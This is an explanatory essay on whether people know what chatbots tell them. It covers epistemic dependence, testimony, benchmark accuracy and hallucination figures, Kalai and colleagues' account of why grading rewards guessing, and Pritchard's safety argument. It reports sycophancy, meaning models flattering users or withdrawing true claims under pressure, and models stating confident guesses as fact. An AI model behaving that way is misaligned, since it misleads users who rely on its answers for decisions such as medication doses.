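# Relying on large language models for knowledge, and how knowledge differs from judgement and wisdom

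## What does it mean to get knowledge from a language model?

A large language model is a computer program that developers train on vast amounts of text so that it can produce text. A chatbot is a product built on such a model. ChatGPT (from OpenAI), Claude (from Anthropic) and Gemini (from Google) are among the best known. People use chatbots for tasks such as drafting letters and writing code, but they often just ask questions to find something out. Does someone who reads a chatbot's answer then know what they asked about? And what would they need, besides correct facts, to decide well? Philosophers were working on both problems long before chatbots existed.

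Suppose a woman caring for her frail father asks a chatbot for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol (acetaminophen). She then asks it whether her father should have the operation a surgeon has proposed. Both answers appear in the same window, in the same confident tone.

The question about the dose has a factual answer. It is the same for most adults and is printed in the leaflet in the packet, where she can check the reply in a minute. The question about the operation requires a judgement. Some facts are relevant, such as how often men in her father's condition come through the surgery well. But she could know all of them and still not know what to do, because the answer also depends on what he wants from the time he has left and how much risk he would accept to get it.

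### How many people ask, and what they ask

OpenAI told reporters in late 2026 that ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February. The Chinese technology site DoNews relayed the figure from Bloomberg in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. Surveys are a better guide than company totals to what people do with chatbots. For *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February. About half (49%) used chatbots, and about half of those did so daily. Of all adults, 42% used chatbots to search for information, 20% for medical advice, 13% for news and 10% for emotional support or advice. The survey also found that 60% of adults read the AI summaries at the top of search results, so at least one adult in ten reads AI-written answers without using a chatbot.

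The health policy organisation KFF (2026) found in May that 29% of US adults used AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years before. In the same poll, 56% felt confident that they could tell true from false in health information from a chatbot, compared with 80% for information from a doctor. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), which also argues for wider use of AI in medicine, reports that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT a healthcare question each day.

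The companies sort their users' messages by purpose, but their categories don't always separate the dose question from the operation question. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* (2025) classified 49% of messages as "asking", 40% as "doing" (having the model draft, plan or program something) and 11% as "expressing". OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) defines asking messages as those in which the user wants information or clarification, which would probably include both of the woman's questions. Asking is still the largest category outside work, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

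Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) separates requests for personal guidance from requests for objective information. Researchers took a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. A classifier then identified about 38,000 of these, or 6%, in which people asked what they themselves should do. Health and wellness made up 27% of this group, careers 26%, relationships 12% and personal finance 11%. The 6% is a rough figure because it covers users of one product and relies on an automatic classifier. The distinction between guidance and information is also less clear than the definition suggests. The researchers list medication dosage among the high-stakes guidance conversations, probably because the maximum dose is a fact but how much to give a particular sick child is already partly a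 judgement.

Some of these people told Claude they had turned to AI because they could not reach or afford a professional. In an earlier KFF poll, from March 2026, 19% of those who used AI for health information said the cost of seeing a provider was a major reason. Without a chatbot, people in this position might get no advice.

### Believing on other people's reasons

The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that nobody could live by finding everything out for themselves, though asking a machine for a dose can look like a lapse from that practice. The paper begins with a list of things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. He can imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all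 of them.

*Epistemic dependence* is this condition of believing something by relying on another person's reasons, which one lacks or could not assess. In Hardwig's description, A has good reasons for believing a statement, *p*, while B lacks them but has good reasons to think that A has them. Here B is the woman, A is a pharmacist and *p* is the statement about the dose. The woman's reasons concern the pharmacist's training and licence, not what paracetamol does to the liver. Hardwig supports this by observing that the case for *p* grows no stronger when B finds out that A has evidence for it. He adds that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who holds the evidence, or the whole chain is unsound.

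Hardwig then considers the weakest position a layperson, B, could be in. B has not carried out the inquiry, may never be able to learn how, cannot assess the expert A's evidence and may not even understand it. Hardwig holds that B's belief can still be rational. Otherwise most beliefs in any complex society would be irrational, and its members would become less rational as the society found out more. He criticises the ideal, which he finds in Kant, that rational people think for themselves. Someone who always followed it would end up with beliefs that were "relatively uninformed, unreliable, crude, untested". He accepts that a layperson may refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the matter, is lying or is bowing to pressure from colleagues. When the best experts disagree, he holds that the rational course is to suspend belief if one can.

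Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a physics paper with 99 authors that reported measurements on short-lived particles. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and five groups went through more than two million pictures to isolate 47 events. No one person could have done the work, and many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper came about. Hardwig concludes that we have to accept one of two uncomfortable claims: either a person can know something without possessing the evidence for it, or in such cases only the community knows it.

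The requirement that the chain end in evidence matters most when we apply the argument to a chatbot. Pharmacologists, not the model, ran the trials of paracetamol. Other people wrote up and repeated their findings, and some of that writing went into the model's training. The chain from those trials to the woman's screen may be sound, but she sees almost none of its links. Hardwig also restricts his argument to claims for which there is evidence, which covers the dose but only part of the question about the operation. The surgeon knows far more than she does about the risks, but it is much less obvious that anyone is an expert on how her father should weigh them.

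### When is it reasonable to take someone's word?

Philosophers use the word *testimony* for one person telling another that something is so, considered as a source of belief. The term covers a pharmacist's remark to a customer as well as a witness's statement in court. Philosophers have long disagreed about what a hearer needs in order to be justified in believing what they are told. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* traces the two sides of this dispute to the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Thomas Reid.

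On the view that descends from Hume, a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. The hearer must also have no undefeated reason to think the statement false. This view rules out gullibility, but the positive reasons are hard to find. If they have to show that testimony in general is reliable, a hearer must check Alice's word against Bill's and Bill's against Carly's, and either goes round in a circle or never stops. It also makes little sense to measure the reliability of testimony in general, since people are very reliable about their own taste in music and much less so about politics. Many defenders therefore ask only for reasons to trust this speaker on this occasion. Critics reply that even this is too much, because three-year-olds have no such reasons and still learn from their parents, and a traveller who asks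 a stranger the way to the hotel seems entitled to believe the answer.

Reid's successors hold that a hearer may believe what people say unless something counts against it. In one of their opponents' counterexamples, you see aliens drop a notebook that appears to be in English, and you read in it that tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. You have no particular reason to doubt the story, yet believing it seems foolish. One compromise requires the speaker to be reliable, but the hearer needs only enough reason that trusting the speaker isn't irrational.

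A chatbot resembles the notebook in that it produces good English from a source quite unlike a human speaker. Philosophers dispute whether its output is testimony at all. Reid defended default trust on the ground that nature (or God) has disposed human beings to tell the truth, to believe what others tell them and to sense when a speaker is not to be trusted. Extending that defence to a computer program would take a separate argument. Unlike the reader of the notebook, a regular user can consult the chatbot's track record. But the complaint about lumping all testimony together applies to that record with some force. The same program produces recipes, drug doses and summaries of case law, and a hundred good recipes are only weak evidence that its doses are correct.

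"He should have the operation" raises a further difficulty because, though not purely moral, it is closer to a moral claim than to a plain factual one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, nobody doubts that you can justifiably believe a taco truck is open because a friend tells you so. It is far less clear whether you can justifiably believe that eating the beef is wrong on the friend's word alone.

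### How a model produces an answer

A language model answers questions by predicting text. *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, by Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, describes how this worked in the chatbots of 2023, and the basic idea still holds. During training, the model is given a run of words and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. It then adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the difference between its prediction and the actual next token. It repeats this over an enormous body of text. When a user types a question, the model generates a likely continuation, token by token.

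A likely continuation isn't necessarily a helpful reply, so developers also train models on feedback. People or other models rate sample answers, and the training shifts the weights towards the kind that scores well, so a model's manner depends partly on what the graders reward. Anthropic's guidance study describes a recent attempt to reduce *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Researchers created artificial scenarios about relationships, had Claude write two responses to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade them against the company's written account of how Claude should behave. The next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions, although Anthropic could not establish how much of the drop came from this training.

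Many chatbots can also search the web. When they do, the program retrieves pages and uses their text to write its reply. Without a search, the reply depends on what the model learned from its training text, which stops at a cut-off date.

Nothing in the prediction step ties good prose to true content. In one test in March 2023, Google's highlighted answer to when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa was 1503, and ChatGPT's was 1802. Models have improved a great deal since then, but they can still state a wrong date as fluently as a right one. In people, fluency is at least some evidence of knowledge. Someone who can talk easily for ten minutes about drug interactions has usually studied them, because that ease takes years to acquire. But a model can be just as fluent on subjects where its training text was sparse or wrong.

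The chat format makes this harder to keep in mind. The program uses the word "I", displays its replies as if someone were typing, and answers follow-up questions. Heersmink and colleagues argue that these features lead some users to treat the program as a kind of person and to trust it too much. Their argument is mainly philosophical, supported by earlier research on chatbots, and they did not measure how much people over-trust current ones. However, the same paper describes the answers as generally accurate, and a program must often get the doses right to predict medical text well.

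### Encyclopedias, search engines and doctors

An encyclopedia article has editors, and every reader sees the same text. If one reader spots a wrong dose, the editors can correct it for everyone who looks afterwards. A chatbot writes a new reply for each person, so the woman may be the only one who ever reads hers, and she might have got a different reply if she had worded her question slightly differently. But she can type in her father's age, his illnesses and the surgeon's letter and get an answer that takes them into account, which an encyclopedia can't give her.

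A search engine leaves more of the choosing to her. It returns a ranked list of pages, and she can see that one comes from a hospital and another from a company selling supplements. That gives her some of the evidence about the source that Hume's side of the dispute requires. A chatbot selects what to include and merges it into a single text. When it searches the web and links to what it found, she can recover some of this information about the sources by opening the links.

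The doctor is the source most like a chatbot in conversation, since both take follow-up questions. A chatbot is also available when the surgery is shut. But a doctor can examine the father and notice that he goes quiet when his daughter mentions the hospital, and may lose a licence over careless advice. Doctors also have interests, and colleagues they may cover for, so Hardwig's grounds for refusing to defer apply to them. A chatbot has no colleagues, though the company behind it has commercial interests.

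### Some working definitions

*Reliability* is the share of a source's answers to a stated kind of question that are correct. We can't say how reliable a chatbot is without specifying whether the questions are about, for example, adult drug doses or the case law of a small country.

*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A well-calibrated source is right 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. Equally reliable sources can differ greatly in calibration. If two sources are both right nine times in ten, but only one signals doubt about the answer it gets wrong, that one is much safer to use because the user knows when to check the leaflet.

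*Understanding* means grasping why something is so and how its parts fit together, not only that it is so. The woman can know the maximum dose without understanding it. If she also understands that the limit applies to the drug and not to the brand, she will think of the cold remedy in the cupboard, which may also contain paracetamol, and count it towards the total.

*Judgement* is the capacity to decide what matters in a particular case, and what to believe or do about it, when no rule settles the question. The daughter needs judgement to decide how well survival figures for men of her father's age apply to a man as weak as he is. *Wisdom* is broader. It combines good judgement about how to live and act with a sound view of what is worth wanting and of the limits of one's knowledge. In the father's case, wisdom would include considering whether he most wants a longer life, and whether his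 daughter is in a position to answer that for him. These are working definitions, and philosophers disagree about how to analyse both terms.

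## How often are the answers right, and why do errors remain?

The best models of late 2026 are right 96% to 98% of the time on simple puzzles, and the best of them scores about 79% on difficult factual questions in fields such as law and health. Results are less consistent when a rule or news story has recently changed, and when a model has to back each claim with a source. Many of these figures come from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of questions that researchers give to many models and mark in the same way.

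### Easy questions, asked many times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a project of Google DeepMind and other parts of Google, tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers wrote more than 300 new questions, each of which at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four attempts. They added variants with different names, wording or pictures, and asked four people to answer each original question without a calculator or the web. They kept a question only if at least three of the four got it right and it passed a check for ambiguity. This left 544 questions, in 136 families of four. Each model answered every question six times, without web search or other tools.

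On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right. A person answering alone got 91% of the original questions right, even though the selection favoured questions that people could answer. The top five models averaged 86% on a stricter measure, which is how often a model would get all four versions of a question right on four tries each (16 correct answers in a row). GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both measures and fell only from 98% to 92%, but Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91% to 63%.

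Even a small error rate sharply lowers the chance that repeated answers are all right. If a model answers a question correctly in five of six attempts, its single-try score is 83%, but its chance of four right answers is 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to pick four attempts leave out the wrong one. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model sometimes got right, where asking twice might expose the problem. The rest came from questions that it got wrong all six times.

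Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mainly because models misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. Extra reasoning did little to fix this. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its score on the strict measure rose from 55% to 98% for arithmetic and symbol tasks, but only from 67% to 70% for vision tasks. In another 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle even though the researchers had changed its key detail.

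People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always solved, but found it easy to count objects and read text in images, where models were weak. How hard a question feels is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will get it right. Someone who photographs a medicine packet instead of typing its name may be giving the model a harder task without realising it. Error rates should be lower than these on ordinary easy questions, since the researchers chose questions that had already caused failures.

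### How many wrong answers is a "hallucination rate" of 4%?

A model can count the mugs using only the picture, but to answer a question about a drug or a statute, it has to recall facts or look them up. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests recall with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including health, law and software engineering. A model can answer or *abstain*, which means declining to answer because it lacks the knowledge. Its net score runs from -100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it by the same amount, and abstentions leave it unchanged.

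When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the leader scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis, the firm that runs it, has since removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads on the harder version with a net score of 67, according to the firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it must be wrong on about 12% and decline or only partly answer the other 9% or so. Models score almost the same on the published questions as on the private ones, so memorised answers probably don't inflate the results much.

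The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate". A *hallucination* usually means any false or invented statement that a model presents as fact, but this rate is narrower. It is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly; the rest are partial answers or abstentions. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at about 4%. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, understandably but wrongly reported that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time".

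If a model is right on 45% of all questions and has a rate of 4.2%, then, ignoring partial answers, it is wrong on 4.2% of the remaining 55%, or 2.3% of all questions. It therefore answers 47.3% of the questions, and about 5% of its answers are wrong. If the rate were 86%, it would be wrong on about 47% of all questions and 51% of its answers.

| Model | Right, of all questions | "Hallucination rate" | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
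|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious example | 45% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 5% |
| Guessing example | 45% | 86% | 47% | 51% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 57% | about 12% | about 13% |

The last row applies the same arithmetic to the leading model. Its rate of about 57% means that it attempts most of the questions it can't answer, but there are few of those. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero, and a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

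### Claims with sources attached

An answer is easier to check if it cites sources, but the citations can be wrong too. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on hard questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, with another model playing the user and asking two follow-up questions. The tested models had to cite a source for their factual claims. For all subjects except programming, an automated judge split each reply into single claims, fetched the cited documents, and counted a claim as a hallucination if the source did not exist or did not support it.

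Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate, at 30%, compared with 60% without search. Search helped most on medical guidelines, where the rate fell from 86% to 29%. It reduced invented references more than misreported ones. On research questions, the share of this model's claims with a faulty reference fell from 39% to 7%, but with search about 30% of claims still went beyond what the cited source supported. Mistakes also persisted within conversations, with 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply, depending on the model, appearing again in later ones.

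These rates overstate how often the models said something false, since a claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't support it. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with human markers on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, while two humans agreed with each other on 93%. The models date from around early 2026, and today's models would probably have lower rates, because newer and larger models generally did better in this study. But a user who sees a real, relevant link under a claim still can't assume the page supports it.

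### News, rules and rumours

Benchmarks with settled answers leave out much of what people ask about, because news and public rules keep changing. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff marked the replies by hand for factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and "civic responsibility", which covers balance on democratic questions. According to the project's first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the central falsehoods on sensitive topics such as asylum support. But some presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave rules that apply in only one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Twenty-two questions are too few to give a general error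 rate, but asking them daily revealed changes that a single round would have missed.

Chatbots did worse in an earlier trial on false claims circulating online, in which Full Fact counted 39 major errors in five months. The error rate can't be calculated without the number of answers Full Fact examined. Most of the models it tested misidentified an AI-generated image of a cabin window on a Ryanair flight as real. Some chatbots gave the right answer a few days later, often citing Full Fact's own articles. In those cases, Hardwig's chain of reliance ended with Full Fact's fact-checkers.

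Chatbots fared better against established propaganda. The broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines. One question, described by Abu-Fadel (2026) in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were better than the search engines at not spreading them. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

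The largest study of news answers, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, dates from 2025. The European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries had journalists assess more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers (TechSpot, *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong*), serious sourcing problems in a third, and major accuracy problems in a fifth. In an earlier BBC study, journalists found significant issues in 51% of answers (Tech.co, *Study*), but the BBC ran that study alone, so the two figures don't measure a trend. The EBU does not appear to have repeated its study since October 2025, and the models behind all four products have changed.

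### Why the figures are so far apart

The choice of questions has the biggest effect on how often models are right. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 models hallucinated at a rate of around 1% on LongFact, a benchmark about well-documented topics, even without web browsing. On their own questions, GPT-5's hallucination rate reached 72%. Results on health tests also depend on the questions. *How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reported that a fifth of the answers five chatbots gave in one test were "highly problematic". HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations, awards points according to criteria written by physicians. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists the model's scores as 58 out of 100 on the main version, 37 on the "Hard" version and 96 on the "Consensus" version. A reply can lose points for leaving out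 something useful, so a score of 58 doesn't mean that 42% of the answers were wrong.

Some tests deliberately use cases that are likely to produce errors. To measure factual errors, OpenAI reruns conversations in which users reported a mistake by an earlier model. GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI warns that the error rates are much higher than in normal use. Such a test is useful for comparing models, but not for estimating how often a user will see an error.

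The error rate also depends on what is counted. Journalists in the EBU study asked whether an answer had any significant problem, while other researchers count single claims. If every reply contained ten claims, and each claim had an independent 2% chance of being wrong, about 18% of replies would contain at least one error.

Finally, companies choose the settings for their tests. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) quotes OpenAI's note that its published scores are the highest achieved at any level of reasoning effort. A user on a faster or cheaper setting may therefore get weaker answers than the model gave in those tests. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, also told the magazine that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

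### Why training leaves errors behind

The most influential recent explanation of why models state falsehoods is *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. The first part of their explanation concerns the stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Kalai and colleagues argue that producing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them. A model that produced only true statements would give them high probability and false ones low probability, so its probabilities could be used to tell the two apart. If the training text offers no way to tell which statements are true, a model that imitates the text will therefore sometimes produce false ones.

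A model can learn spelling from millions of examples because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so seeing a million people's birthdays doesn't help a model predict the next person's. Kalai and colleagues show that for such facts, the error rate after the first stage of training should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

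An old statistical result, the Good-Turing estimate, explains why the facts a model has seen can predict its errors. It uses things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species that appear only once in the notebook, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. Similarly, a training text full of facts that occur only once probably leaves out many similar facts. If a question asks for a birthday that the text left out, the model can only guess among 365 dates and will almost always be wrong.

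This result doesn't make hallucination inevitable, because a model could say "I don't know" whenever it lacked the fact. The limit applies to a model that faithfully imitates its training text, and people rarely write that they don't know someone's birthday. The argument about rare facts also doesn't cover every error. A model that miscounts mugs isn't missing a fact, and Kalai and colleagues list other causes, including falsehoods in the training text. Web search can supply a missing birthday, but if the search finds nothing, the model still has to either guess or say it doesn't know.

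### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

The second part of the argument is that later training and testing could teach models to abstain, but often teach them to guess. Most prominent benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right, even one in 365, therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. Students have the same reason to fill in every blank on an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers. Developers who choose between models by such scores will favour the ones that guess.

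Fan and colleagues found behaviour that fits this account when they asked models short questions about obscure real artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models abstained more often on the invented items and gave false answers more often about the obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that a real but little-known painting leaves some traces in the training text, so a guess has some chance of being right.

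Kalai and colleagues propose to change the marking. The question would state a confidence threshold, *t*, and tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds *t*. A right answer would still earn one point and an abstention zero, but a wrong answer would cost *t*/(1 - *t*) points. The expected score for answering is then

*p* - (1 - *p*) × *t*/(1 - *t*).

Answering is worthwhile if this is greater than zero. Multiplying through by (1 - *t*) gives *p*(1 - *t*) > (1 - *p*)*t*. The *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*. A wrong answer loses one point at a threshold of 50%, three at 75%, and nine at 90%.

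The net score of AA-Omniscience subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. That may be reasonable for a quiz, but a woman who asks about her father's paracetamol would want a threshold closer to 99%, where a wrong answer loses 99 points. The choice of threshold can reverse the ranking of models. With a penalty of one point, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 67 and the cautious example in the table scores about 43. With a penalty of nine and the same answers, Claude Fable 5.2 falls to about -29 while the cautious model still scores 24. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Claude Fable 5.2, which might abstain more if it were told about the heavier penalty.

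### Abstention and calibration since then

Kalai and colleagues wanted the main benchmarks to change, because a few separate hallucination tests would not outweigh the many that reward guessing. This has happened only partly. Artificial Analysis now includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a widely used overall ranking. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, a model's accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and its success at avoiding hallucinations makes up 5%. Artificial Analysis also says that its version of a legal benchmark gives no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other criterion. But *Humanity's First Exam*, which appeared more than a year after the proposal, still marks answers as simply right or wrong. This matters less for that exam, because its questions contain what a model needs to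 answer them.

Fan and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 declined to answer questions about obscure facts significantly more often when it reasoned first, whereas DeepSeek's models tended to decline less often when they did so.

A penalty for errors only works well if a model's confidence is calibrated. Suppose a model is 80% confident in a set of answers but only 60% of them are right. With a threshold of 75%, it will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per question, when abstaining would have scored zero. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an earlier OpenAI measurement of the 2023 model GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. After the first stage of training, the probabilities it assigned to its answers closely matched its accuracy. After further training on feedback, the match was clearly worse.

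Users see the model's words, not those probabilities. Abstention rates don't measure how well the words are calibrated, because they record whether a model answered, not how sure it sounded. Kelly and colleagues' analysis of wrong answers is closer to such a measure. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their wrong answers, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The researchers did not count hedges in correct answers, so Anthropic's models may just hedge more often overall. A confident tone may therefore mean different things in different companies' chatbots.

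## If an answer is true and you simply trust it, do you know it?

Suppose the chatbot gives the woman the right maximum dose of paracetamol, and she believes it without opening the leaflet. Her belief is true, but most philosophers think knowledge requires more than true belief, because people can be right by luck. Schneider (2024), in *Chatbot Epistemology*, describes someone who, under a delusion, sends a friend to an imaginary coffeehouse on Union Street. By coincidence, a real one opened there the day before. The deluded person is right that the street has a coffeehouse, but only by luck, so the belief isn't knowledge.

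Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, argues that someone who simply trusts a chatbot doesn't know either, even if the chatbot is nearly always right. The argument runs as follows:

1. You know something only if your belief is *safe*, which means that you formed it in such a way that it could not easily have been false. (This has nothing to do with "AI safety".)
2. A source can be right nearly every time and still be one that could easily have been wrong.
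3. Generative AI is a source of this kind, because it is indifferent to whether its output is true.
4. So if your only reason for believing something is that it came from generative AI, you do not know it.

Pritchard illustrates safety with a thrill-seeker who dangles from the side of a penthouse. The thrill-seeker hasn't fallen, but would after one slip of the hand. Someone watching television inside the apartment hasn't fallen either, but much would have to change before they did. A safe belief is similarly far from being false.

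### Can a source be 99% reliable and still unsafe?

Pritchard's main example is a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail whenever someone pulls the cord. Nobody would trust it, and Pritchard's explanation is that its opening is fragile. A simpler explanation is that one jump in a hundred would kill the skydiver. To tell the explanations apart, we would need a parachute that nearly fails on every jump but fails on only one in ten million. It is less obvious that a sensible skydiver would refuse that one.

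The lottery is a better example for Pritchard. Someone who concludes from the odds alone that their ticket has lost is almost certain to be right. Yet they don't know that it has lost, and you would be appalled if a friend tore up your ticket because of the odds. Someone who checks the ticket against a respected newspaper does know. This is puzzling if only reliability counts. If the chance of winning is one in 10 million and the newspaper misprints one set of winning numbers in 100,000, the belief based on the odds is 100 times less likely to be false than a reader's belief about the winning numbers. Pritchard's explanation is that a win needed only a few balls to fall differently, whereas newspapers go to great lengths to print the right numbers.

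Another explanation of the lottery case is that reasoning from the odds has no connection with this particular draw, since the odds are the same whether the ticket has won or lost, while the newspaper's numbers came from the draw itself. On this explanation, a chatbot's answer about paracetamol is more like the newspaper's numbers, because it comes from pharmacologists' findings through the training text. A guess at a birthday that the training text left out has no such connection with the actual date.

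### Are models indifferent to the truth?

Pritchard describes language models using Johan Fredrikzon's term "epistemic indifference". According to Pritchard, a model that invents a source is neither trying to be accurate, as a mistaken expert is, nor saying what it believes to be false, as a liar is. It usually produces true statements, but only because it was trained to imitate what knowledgeable people would say.

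As evidence, Pritchard points out that a chatbot usually withdraws a false claim as soon as the user challenges it, which a confused person or a determined liar probably wouldn't do. But a sycophantic model may also withdraw true claims under pressure, so we can infer little from a quick retraction about how the model produced the original answer. Sycophancy may support Pritchard's conclusion in another way, because if the woman would have got a different dose by sounding doubtful, the one she got could easily have been wrong.

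Pritchard also notes that changes to an image too small for a person to notice can make a model misdescribe it. The study cited for this is from 2019, before today's chatbots existed, but images still cause most of the best models' errors on easy questions.

Indifference to the truth also doesn't make a source unsafe. Pritchard compares a model to a thermometer, since neither can believe what it reports. A thermometer is indifferent to the truth, yet its readings are safe because the liquid expands as the air warms. A model's answers are safe if something similar ties them to the facts. Thousands of texts that agree with one another may do this for a common drug dose, but there may be nothing to do it for an obscure fact, and then the model guesses.

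The charge of indifference is better known as the charge that chatbots produce bullshit, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt described as speech by someone who does not care whether it is true. In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that this word suits chatbots better than "hallucination", which suggests that a model normally perceives the world and sometimes misperceives it. In their view, developers designed these programs to produce text that reads as if a person wrote it, not to convey truths. They call bullshit "soft" when the speaker merely lacks concern for truth, and "hard" when the speaker also means to mislead people about what he is doing. They are confident that chatbots produce the soft kind, but more tentative about the hard kind, which seems to require intentions. Pritchard thinks the untrustworthiness of AI explains why people so often compare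 its output to bullshit.

One reply is that only something capable of caring can be indifferent, so a language model can't bullshit any more than a thermometer can. Hicks, Humphries and Slater can answer that the soft version of the charge depends on what a system is designed to do, and a thermometer is designed to track the temperature. But then the charge depends on how developers train their models, and besides training them to imitate text, developers now reward correct answers and connect the models to search engines. If Kalai and colleagues are right, models keep guessing partly because of how tests are marked, which people could change. A defender of the charge could still say that graders reward what looks true to them. But the charge is about how the text is produced, and a model could deserve it and still be a safe source on common drugs.

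### How easily could this answer have been wrong?

Pritchard treats generative AI as a single source. But whether the woman formed her belief in a safe way depends on how we describe her method. If her method was asking a chatbot, she could easily have got a false answer, since chatbots invent court cases and miscount mugs. If it was asking a particular model, with or without web search, for the adult dose of a very common drug, it may be that she could not easily have got one. Philosophers call this the *generality problem*, and they have no agreed solution to it.

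Pritchard's own example relies on a narrow description of the source. The safe source is a respected newspaper's lottery results, not newspapers in general, and respected news outlets do get other things wrong. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026), an article for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, gives the date of the ruling as Friday, 12 June, but the judgment is dated 28 May. A reader who trusted the article would have been wrong about the date but right about what the court decided. Experts are also more reliable on some questions than others. A pharmacist is a safe source on paracetamol, but perhaps not on a drug she last dispensed ten years ago.

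Pritchard accepts that experts make mistakes, but argues that their mistakes differ in kind from a model's. Safety, however, depends on how easily a source could have been wrong, whatever the reason. If weakness on some topics disqualifies a source altogether, newspapers and experts are disqualified too. If we instead judge them topic by topic, we should judge models the same way.

Pritchard's best reply would probably be that a model makes errors on surprising topics, so a user can't tell which topics are safe. The user is then like the driver in a well-known thought experiment, who looks at the only real barn in a county full of painted barn fronts. The driver's eyesight is fine, but almost any other "barn" nearby would have fooled him. Philosophers disagree about whether he knows that he is looking at a barn.

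Some tests come close to measuring safety. A score for single answers measures reliability, while Kelly and colleagues' stricter measure also covers what would have happened if the user had reworded the question or asked again. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell much more on this measure than GPT-6.2 Astra's did, so two models that look reliable can differ a good deal in safety. Safety also varies between questions. If a model gets a question right on only some tries, a user who sees a right answer has been somewhat lucky.

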